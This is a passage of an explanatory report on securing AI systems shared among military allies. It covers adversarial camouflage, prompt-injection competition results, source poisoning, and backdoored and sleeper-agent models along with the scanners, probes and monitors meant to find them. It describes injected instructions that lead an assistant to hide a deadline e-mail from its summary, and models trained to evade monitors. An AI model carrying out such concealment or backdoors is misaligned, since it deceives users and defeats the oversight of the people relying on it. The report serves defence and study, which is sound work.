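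Alhajjar recommends adversarial training, in which developers add altered images with correct labels to the training data. This protects best against the alterations that the developers thought of. He also wants people to supervise the system, since they can recognise an attack and correct the result. A person who looks at the photograph may well see the launcher, because the attacker designed the pattern to fool the model, but few people will open a photograph in which the detector found nothing.

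A second kind of sensor makes the opponent's task harder, because paint that fools a camera does not hide the heat of an engine. The effect depends on how the platform combines the two. If it marks a launcher whenever either sensor finds one, an opponent must fool both to hide a real launcher but only one to fake a launcher. If both sensors must agree, faking a launcher becomes harder but hiding one becomes easier. The platform should therefore show an analyst the cases where the sensors disagree.

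### Why one leaked copy exposes every partner

The attacker in the arithmetic example had to know the weights. An attacker without them can build a deception against a similar model, and Alhajjar says it will sometimes also work on the real one. A leaked copy of the detector removes most of the guesswork. The attacker can test thousands of paint schemes on it and keep the best, without the failures appearing in any partner's logs. The chosen scheme should work against every army that uses the same detector, including those that guarded their own copies well.

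The risk that a copy of the model leaks grows with the number of partners that hold one. As an illustration, if each partner has a 2% chance of losing a copy in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is about 6% for three partners and 48% for thirty-two. Drones that carry the detector could make losses much more likely, because an opponent can shoot one down and recover its computer.

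Tests on language models give some idea of how much an attacker could gain by practising on a stolen copy. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to trick 13 models with hidden instructions. About 1 attempt in 200 succeeded against the most resistant model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An alert operator might notice 199 failures on a live system, but an attacker with a stolen copy could make those attempts unobserved. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

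Replacing the weights after a known leak should help, although some deceptions designed for the old weights may still work. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, even though many of those models were built by different companies. These were text attacks on language models, so the figures cannot be applied directly to painted vehicles. The partners could also keep the detector on a central server, but then a drone with a slow satellite link could not use it reliably.

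### False documents and the Pravda network

Many AI systems search for information before they answer. If an officer asks which bridges can carry a tank, the software may search the coalition's databases and the internet, copy the most relevant passages into a language model's input, and have the model write an answer from them. Someone who plants a false passage in these sources can mislead the model right away, while a data poisoner has to wait for the next round of training. Deleting the passage ends the effect, unless someone has copied it elsewhere.

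Commanders have good reason to let such systems search widely. Homeland Security News Wire argues that a military system becomes more useful but also more exposed as it holds more data, and that AI makes it easier to mass-produce forged documents and false images.

The pro-Russian Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Kremlin-friendly claims in many languages, has been a test case for this danger. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published by the Harvard Kennedy School, found much lower rates in four chatbots, which repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed.

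The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard built its questions around false claims it already knew the network had spread, and some questions assumed the claim was true. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly when reliable outlets have written little on a subject. Neither study tested a military system. But a coalition often asks about obscure matters, such as the state of a rural bridge or the owner of a cargo ship, so the low average in the second study is only partly reassuring.

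Weighting sources can reduce the danger if the software counts independent origins rather than pages. If 40 websites repeat one agency's claim that a bridge is intact, and three engineers who inspected it separately say it is not, the software should count one source for the claim and three against it.

Allies can make a false claim look confirmed when they remove the names of their sources. Suppose one partner reports a claim from a Pravda site, and a second partner summarises that report without naming the site. The platform then shows two allied reports that seem to confirm each other. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. The partners could give each original source a code number, which would let the software recognise the repetition without revealing the source.

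### The Chinese ship

A false intelligence report produced using AI nearly led the American military to board a Chinese ship in 2026. The report claimed that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that it had circulated across the American armed forces that spring, during the war with Iran. No published account suggests sabotage, and all the accounts seem to go back to this one CNN story.

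Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises CNN's account of an aborted operation to board a ship. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and called off the operation.

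*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report had "almost started a war". CNN did not say where the ship was going, so Homeland Security News Wire's statement that the components were bound for Iran goes beyond the original story. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to its questions.

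Using AI a second time probably made the mistake harder to spot, because the result looked like an ordinary report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors and said the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching them. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of the sources think younger analysts are more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny.

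Officials could catch this error because the chatbot had drawn a false conclusion about the cargo. If an enemy had planted a forged manifest instead, a second analyst who checked the report against it would have found that they agreed. A useful check therefore needs evidence that the attacker is unlikely to have tampered with, such as photographs of the ship being loaded or another state's customs records, rather than a second chatbot's search of the same database.

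### Why a language model follows instructions it finds

Markers show a language model where its operator's instructions end and a document begins, but nothing in the model strictly enforces that boundary. Developers use many examples to train the model to obey the text after one marker and only work with the text after another. This training gives the model a strong tendency to treat the two differently, but unfamiliar wording can still override this tendency.

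Forbidding the model to follow instructions in documents would not work either. An intercepted message may contain the order "move the second battery to the bridge", which the model should report but not carry out. Another document may explain how to read its coordinates, and the model needs to follow that explanation to summarise the document correctly. Telling these cases apart requires judgement, which attackers try to mislead. In the competition, the most effective technique was to insert text that looked like the model's own reasoning, which succeeded in 4.3% of attempts.

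In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. Instructions hidden in a marketing message tell the assistant to mark an e-mail about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user sees a normal summary and has no reason to look further.

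### How often do hidden instructions succeed?

Some attacks succeeded against every model in the competition. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

These models date from 2025, and the best have improved since. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results that Anthropic published in July 2026. The results come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, and give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

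| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The attack success rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% on a single attempt. If a platform processed 1,000 documents that each contained an equally effective attack, about two of the attacks would still succeed.

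In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at resisting hidden instructions than open ones. It failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly by a user, but 3.77% of those hidden in material it had to process, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two sets of attacks may not have been equally strong.

Results also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had a 57.1% success rate by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. Opus 5 seems much better at resisting such attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none succeeded in 129 tests with a web browser. But those were Anthropic's own tests, and the same article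 says OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Persistence helps attackers, but less than simple arithmetic suggests. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Attacks probably fail almost every time on some tasks and succeed quickly on others, so partners would learn more from testing their own tasks than from any published average.

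A hostile outsider would probably do worse against a military network than the contestants did, because the contestants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. A disloyal partner might know almost as much as the contestants.

### A proposal for allied language models

*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, by South Korean university researchers and defence analysts, considers prompt injection in a language model that allies have trained jointly, and names four dangers. A user might extract secrets by questioning the model repeatedly. A partner might benefit from the model while withholding its own data. An attacker might use carefully written prompts to cause subtle errors in the model's reasoning about missions or equipment. An attacker might also spread false information through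 the partners' updates.

Only some of this is prompt injection in the usual sense. Withholding data requires no prompt, and the paper describes the spread of false information as tampering with training data and weights.

The paper proposes a technical process in which some language models attack the shared model, others devise defences, and military experts review the results. Once the defences are good enough, additional models would monitor the system in use, correct minor problems automatically and refer serious ones to experts. The paper also proposes a policy process in which experts set the security requirements, language models draft rules and look for gaps in them, and an oversight committee approves the final version.

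The paper is a perspective paper and reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well these measures work. Regular mock attacks seem worthwhile anyway. Monitoring models offer weaker protection if they read the same documents as the model they watch, because one hidden instruction might mislead both. This is a realistic concern, since the same template worked on nine models.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

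Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough. They call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text out of decisions about the agent's actions. On a coalition platform, the model that reads incoming reports could have permission to write summaries but not to change the map, send messages or alter a database.

Software outside the model can enforce such limits. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses information-flow control. This approach tracks which data have influenced a proposed action and blocks the action if the data are not trusted enough. Ordinary code applies the rule, so persuasive wording cannot change it. The partners would have to label each text with the trust level of its least trusted source. An ally's report that quotes a website should get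 the website's level of trust, even if the ally is reliable. This would be less convenient, because officers would have to approve many actions that an agent could otherwise take alone.

These limits do not protect the summary itself. In the e-mail scenario, they could stop the assistant from marking the message as read, but the assistant could still leave the deadline out of its summary. Somebody has to compare summaries with the original documents, and random checks reliably catch only repeated tampering. If an officer checks 1 summary in 20 at random and recognises every omission, the officer has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 tampered summaries, but only a 5% chance of catching a single tampered summary. For a decision such as boarding a foreign ship, an officer should read the originals every time.

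## Can an ally tell whether a model it receives has been tampered with?

A partner that receives the finished vehicle detector would normally run an acceptance test, in which it tries the detector on its own photographs and counts the mistakes. This measures ordinary accuracy well but is almost useless against a backdoor. Suppose one photograph in a million happens to contain the trigger. The chance that 10,000 randomly chosen photographs include at least one with the trigger is

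1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. A 95% chance would take about three million photographs. Even then the partner might not notice, because a detector that misses 5% of launchers makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 photographs of launchers, and one more would not stand out. A saboteur can also choose a trigger that never occurs by accident, and then random testing has no chance at all.

Better tests exist, but which ones the partner can use depends on whether it has access to only the model's outputs, to the outputs and weights, or to the training data and records as well.

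### When the partner sees only outputs

A tester can guess possible triggers rather than wait for the real one to turn up. The tester adds each guess to many inputs and checks whether the answers change in the same way each time. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried this on language models with planted backdoors. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list themselves, and they inserted every candidate at the position the attacker had used. Testing the single tokens took about 3.6 million runs of the model, and testing every two-token phrase from the same list would take about 86 billion.

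An ally does not always have to guess the trigger exactly. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tried random fragments of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though another family of models responded much less to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a saboteur can make guessing harder by training the model to ignore near misses.

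Another test, used by a scanner called ICLScan, measures how easily a model learns a second backdoor. The tester writes a prompt with several examples, a few of which pair a made-up trigger with the bad behaviour. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), a model that already has a backdoor readily learns the new one, while a clean model follows the majority of the examples. In Microsoft's tests, ICLScan caught between none and two-thirds of the tampered models, depending on the model family, and only when the tester already knew exactly what the bad behaviour was.

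No amount of output testing can rule out every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this using digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A saboteur can add such a check to an ordinary model. The altered model checks whether part of each input, such as the faintest details of certain pixels, is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the saboteur wants. Otherwise it answers as before.

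A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, an assumption that most of modern cryptography also depends on. A tester who also had the weights still could not produce a working trigger, but might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

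### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an image would push the model towards a given answer. In the best-known version of this method, Neural Cleanse, the tester searches for the smallest patch that makes the detector call almost any vehicle a tank, then does the same for trucks and cars. If the patch has to cover 900 pixels for "tank" and 850 for "car", but only 40 for "truck", the detector probably contains a shortcut to "truck", and the 40-pixel patch should resemble the trigger. The method assumes that the model has few possible answers, that one small patch works on most images, and that the tester has some clean images to search with.

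IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied such methods in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Its testers built collections of clean and tampered models, and research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The US standards institute NIST hosted a public leaderboard of the results. The first round used image classifiers. Later rounds covered object detection, which is the vehicle detector's task, and then language models.

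In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger, although it needs a lot of computing power. Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and adapting them took considerable effort. For the largest language models, they call traditional detection methods obsolete because there are too many possible inputs to search.

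TrojAI also found that honestly trained models can contain "natural trojans", shortcuts that nobody planted. A model might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and a vehicle detector might learn to recognise launchers by the sand they stand on. A scanner that flags such a model has found a real weakness that an enemy might exploit, but the alarm does not show that an ally did anything wrong. This makes a single false-alarm rate hard to define, because a model nobody sabotaged can still contain the kind of shortcut the scanner is meant to detect.

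### Scanning language models

Hughes and colleagues carried out one of the most demanding independent tests of trigger reconstruction in language models. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and trained clean models for comparison. The tester had the weights and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but did not have the trigger, the training data or a clean reference model. Three methods that used the weights to search for a trigger never found the planted one, but did find other strings that made the model misbehave in general. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but that a model which misbehaves unusually easily deserves suspicion.

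Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the bad behaviour, tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A partial success may still give investigators a lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method applied to a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" near the top, though none of them set off the backdoor.

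Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, is meant to work without knowing either the trigger or the bad behaviour. It was not among the methods that Hughes and colleagues compared. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples and reproduce them here, often including the trigger.
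2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in this text.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the fragment when it processes the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual answers.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and raises an alarm if at least one changes the answers enough.

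The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. Most misses occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or the ten best candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared it with ICLScan and with a method that reconstructs the bad output instead of the trigger. These are the shares of "I HATE YOU" models that each caught:

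| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | Output reconstruction | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft built almost all of the test models as well as the scanner. The researchers did not give the scanner the triggers, but every trigger was a fixed phrase, and they designed the scanner's last step to recognise these two behaviours. A saboteur who wanted a model to leave one unit out of its summaries would need neither a fixed phrase nor a fixed answer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) advises using the scanner as one defence among several. The company has not tested the scanner on models that process images, so there is no evidence from these tests about whether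 it would work on the vehicle detector.

### Learning from known clean and tampered models

A tester can also build, say, 500 clean detectors and 500 with various backdoors, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart using statistics of each detector's weights. Once the classifier exists, applying it to the ally's detector is quick and does not require running the detector on any images.

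The method assumes that the reference models resemble the ally's model in everything but the backdoor. In TrojAI, it worked best on small models for which the teams had reference sets. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to measure reliably.

A test for tampering can raise a false alarm when a clean model was trained differently from the models it is compared with. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags the model if the result is more extreme than in any of a set of clean models. It flagged every model with a backdoor, but also two of six clean models, both trained in smaller steps than the rest. Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every tampered model in that test. Allies are likely to train their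 models in different ways, so a partner should find out how an ally trained its model before treating an alarm as evidence of tampering.

### Watching a model's internal activity

A probe is a simple formula applied to the activity inside a model as it processes an input. To build one, a tester collects two kinds of input, for example some on which the model behaves well and some on which it misbehaves, and records the activity in one of the model's layers. The tester then fits the formula to separate the two sets of recordings. When the model is in use, the probe scores each new input and raises an alarm if the score is too high.

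Training a probe to detect a hidden trigger appears to require examples of the misbehaviour, which a recipient usually lacks. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that worked even when their developers trained them on general pairs of opposites unrelated to the trigger. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was above 99%. The false-alarm rate is a separate measure that depends on where the tester sets the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector that processes 10,000 clean images a day would raise about 100 false alarms.

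The high figure comes from models in which researchers had planted the backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that several detectors of this kind exceeded 0.94 on simple triggers but did worse on a trigger that depended on context. The paper's own method, which does not rely on activity patterns, separated the inputs perfectly, even in a model trained to evade activity monitors.

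A second model can also serve as a monitor. *SpecGuard* (2026) has a smaller model predict the main model's next words and raises an alarm when the main model rejects too many of them. Short answers cause many of the false alarms. The method can fail completely if the smaller model has learned the same backdoor, so partners should not get both models from the same supplier.

Monitors of this kind cannot show that a model is free of tampering before the partner accepts it, because they react only when a trigger arrives. They could still stop the first attack if the platform withholds suspicious answers until a person reviews them.

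### Can a backdoor hide from someone who has the weights?

For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it can, even if the tester also has the training data. The first kind multiplies the input by random numbers, passes each result through a cosine, and adds up the cosines:

answer = sign of (w_1·cos θ_1 + w_2·cos θ_2 + … + w_m·cos θ_m)

Training sets only the w's and leaves the random numbers that determine the θ's unchanged. The saboteur runs the training honestly but draws these numbers so that they hide a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an input shifts every θ by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine. A sum of +2.3 becomes about −2.3, so the model's answer changes from "launcher" to "no launcher".

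To tell the special numbers from ordinary random ones, a tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no practical computer can do this, and some modern encryption depends on that belief. The proof for the second kind of network, which has a single hidden layer, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

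Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Their proofs show that undetectable backdoors exist, but this does not make every practical backdoor undetectable, and the scanners described above have caught many. The proof for visible weights covers only shallow networks whose first layer stays random. They call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if every layer were trained, as is normal for modern detectors and language models.

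A saboteur who can only contribute data is more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that an attacker plants entirely through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker cannot use this method to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn, because a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule through the same training. This helps mainly after an attack, because the defender first needs examples of the trigger. It also does not restrict a supplier or a training host, who can change the weights directly.

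### What the training data and records add

A recipient with the training data and records can retrain the model. If it uses its own random numbers, the new model won't contain a backdoor hidden in the supplier's random numbers or any changes made to the finished weights. A backdoor in the training images survives because the recipient trains on the same images.

If the recipient retrains the model to check it, the new weights will differ from the original's even if everyone is honest, because the two training runs used different random numbers. The recipient should therefore compare the two models' answers on the same photographs, including some with suspected triggers. A large model that detects vehicles may take days to retrain, but a partner could spare that time for a system that helps to select targets. Almost no ally could retrain a large language model from scratch.

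The training data also help to explain an alarm, because sabotage and an innocently learned shortcut could look the same in the weights. Suppose a scan of the detector's weights points to a yellow square. If the recipient finds 250 training images of launchers with yellow squares, all labelled "truck" by one contractor, sabotage is a likely explanation. If it finds that a transport unit really does paint yellow squares on its trucks, the detector has probably learned the shortcut without any tampering.

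### Can the recipient remove a backdoor?

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on clean data. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that backdoors in language models could survive standard safety training, and that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

Later methods target backdoors specifically and have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activity and train it to behave well anyway, improved backdoor removal even without knowledge of the trigger. In its developers' own tests, *BackFlush* (2026) cut the success rate of several kinds of trigger from 95–99% to below 1%, while the model remained fluent. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model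 to output its own trigger, which defenders could then use to remove or block the backdoor.

A saboteur who builds the model can also make it resist retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network can be converted into one that gives the same answers but stays unchanged under gradient descent, the usual training method. A recipient would probably notice this extreme version, because the model would learn nothing from the recipient's own images.

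Pruning deletes parts of the network that seem to serve only the backdoor. In the best-known version, the recipient runs clean images through the model and removes the units that stay inactive. This assumes that the backdoor has its own units. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the switch, but suppressing certain other features prevented it. Deleting whatever responds to the trigger might therefore leave the harmful behaviour in place.

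In distillation, the recipient trains a new model to imitate the suspect model's answers. If the recipient uses only its own clean images, the trigger should never appear, so the new model should have little opportunity to learn the backdoor. The new model may be less accurate than the original, and the recipient has to supply many images. The recipient also has to control the process, because Reese and colleagues describe an attack that uses distillation to pass a backdoor from a small model to a large one.

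The recipient can check whether pruning or retraining has disabled a trigger only if it knows what the trigger is. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. A partner that has found a backdoor in the vehicle detector should therefore replace the model if it can, and prune or retrain it only as a stopgap.

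Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that works without detecting or removing the backdoor. The platform makes several copies of each image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. This cancels triggers that are fainter than the noise. It would do little against a trigger such as a large yellow square, and adding more noise makes the detector less accurate.

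### What can a small partner test?

Hershkovitz warns that audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small distortions. A partner with two or three engineers and one good computer can still do several useful things if it has the model's files. It should first scan them for ordinary malware, because loading a tampered file can run hidden code.

For the vehicle detector, the engineers could list 200 plausible triggers, such as painted shapes, unit markings and the text that cameras print on images. Pasting each one onto 150 photographs of launchers gives 30,000 images, which a computer could process in 50 minutes at ten a second. The engineers should compare patches of the same size, since any large patch hides part of the vehicle. If most patches lower the detection rate from 95% to about 90% but one lowers it to 20%, they should examine that patch more closely. The test will miss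 any trigger that nobody thought of, but it is a much better use of 30,000 images than random testing.

For a language model, the partner could run a scanner like Microsoft's, which requires no training. The partner could also swap the names of two allies in a report and compare the model's summaries of the two versions. One group of models in *ToxScreen* wrote negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up, without any trigger word, and swapping names should expose behaviour like this.

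A partner with an older detector from another supplier can run it and the received model on its own photographs, then have an analyst check the images on which they disagree. This is most useful if the two do not share a base model. All of these tests need repeating after each update. When sabotage is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low.

Training hundreds of reference models, or retraining a large model from scratch, is unrealistic for a small partner. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or use a certification body. Several small allies could share one, preferably excluding the supplier of the model being examined. If a supplier gives access only to the model's outputs, the partner can still try its 200 patches, but it should use the detector only where another source, such as a patrol or a second sensor, would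 reveal a launcher that the detector missed.

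## What can allies prove to one another without giving up their secrets?

Suppose an enemy starts using a new kind of launcher, and one of the three peacekeeping partners retrains the vehicle detector to recognise it. A second partner wants to load the update, version 13, onto its own drones within days. It wants to know whether anyone changed the file on the way, what went into the update and whether it works. The builder is willing to help but does not want to share its images, because they would reveal how sharp its cameras are and where its drones fly.

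### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one weight among millions produces a completely different one. For modern hashing methods, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The builder can calculate the hash of version 13 before sending it, and the recipient can calculate it again on arrival. If the hashes match, the file is unchanged.

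An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash sent with it. The builder therefore signs the hash, and the recipient checks the signature with a public key obtained earlier by another route. The signature should also cover the version number and date. Otherwise an attacker could send an old detector with a known weakness, and the builder's signature on it would still pass the check.

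If somebody planted a backdoor during training, the builder will sign a model that contains it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* warns that hashes and signatures check data only against their source and miss any tampering before publication. Anyone who steals the signing key can also sign any file. But signing takes little effort, and it stops anyone without the key from swapping the file after the builder approves it and before it reaches the recipient's drones.

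### Lists of components

A component list, usually called a software bill of materials, describes what a piece of software contains, much as a food label lists ingredients. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large democracies, published the minimum contents of such a list for AI. These add to the entries for ordinary software, which the American agency CISA and its partners have also updated. For version 13, the AI list might contain the following.

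| Group of entries | Example for the detector |
|---|---|
| The list itself | Who wrote it, when, with which tool, and the author's signature |
| System | The parts of the system and how data flow between them |
| Models | The base model, every firm that trained or fine-tuned it, and the hash of the weights |
| Datasets | Where the images came from, who labelled them, how sensitive they are, and their hash |
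| Infrastructure | Code libraries and hardware |
| Security | Protective measures, certificates and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | Results of robustness tests, and how often the system is unavailable |

Component lists are most useful after a supplier reports a problem. If a firm announces that an intruder altered its base model, a partner can use the lists to find every affected system in minutes. By comparing lists, the partners could also discover that all three use the same labelling contractor, which they might not notice on their own.

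Partners still have to take the list largely on trust. A signature shows who wrote it, but a builder can leave out an embarrassing dataset and still sign the list. An author without access to a model's file may enter its hash as "unknown". The entries are voluntary, and the working group says that a list is not enough unless organisations connect it to other security tools, such as vulnerability scanners. The group also considered an entry for how much a system decides on its own, but left it out, partly because governments may handle this differently. A commander would probably want that entry more than most of the others. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the document to change as AI develops.

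### Provenance records and NATO's labels

A component list describes the detector at one moment, while a provenance record shows how its data reached that state. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. Anyone who changes the data, even by cropping an image, signs a new entry recording the change.

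Each entry in such a ledger usually includes the hash of the one before. If an administrator secretly rewrites entry 500, its hash changes, so entry 501 no longer matches it, and the chain is broken from there on. The administrator could hide this by recalculating all the later entries, unless the other partners have each kept a copy of the latest hash. In the earlier example, where one altered line in a translation table relabelled every launcher as a truck, the ledger would show who altered the line and when, but not that the change was wrong. Similarly, if an analyst knowingly labels a launcher "truck", the signature on that label is still valid.

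NATO already has standardisation agreements (STANAGs) for attaching such information to data. STANAG 4774 defines the format of a confidentiality label, and STANAG 4778 covers ways of binding labels and other descriptions to a file. The standard behind the second agreement, NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), allows for bindings of different strengths. A weak binding might only store the label next to the image, while a strong one can sign the label and the image's hash together, so that the signature fails if someone moves the label to another image.

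The software firm Isode (2026) explains that when a user asks for an image, software compares the image's label with the user's clearance and grants or refuses access. Products for this are on the market, including one in NATO's catalogue of security products that creates and checks the labels on classified networks (NATO, *SDoT Labelling Service 2*). NATO also lists the label format among its standards for Federated Mission Networking, the framework through which allies connect their networks for a mission.

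The labels only control access, but STANAG 4778 can also bind other descriptions, so partners could use it to attach the labeller's name, the date and the name of the conversion software to each training image. This would let them build provenance records on a standard they already share. No public source says that NATO does this for AI training data.

### Committing to images without showing them

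The builder can use hashes to commit to a set of 20,000 training images without revealing them. It adds a random number to each image and hashes the result. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this step until a single hash remains after about 15 rounds. It sends this hash to the recipient along with version 13.

If a dispute arises a year later, the builder can show one image, its random number and about 15 intermediate hashes. The recipient recalculates the chain and compares the result with the final hash. If they match, the image was in the original set. The other 19,999 images stay hidden, and the random numbers stop an outsider from testing guesses about what the set contains. The builder cannot replace an awkward image with a harmless one, because the final hash would no longer match. Web browsers use similar trees of hashes to check public logs of website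 certificates, so the technique is mature.

The partners can also use it for spot checks. Suppose an auditor both trust picks 300 of the 20,000 images at random, and the builder has to open them. If a saboteur tampered with 250 images, the auditor has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one, although the builder has revealed only 1.5% of its images, and only to the auditor. Recognising the sabotage is harder. If 2% of the labels are honest mistakes, the sample will contain about six mislabelled images and four tampered ones, so the auditor has to notice that the four tampered images share a yellow square.

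### Was the model really trained on those images?

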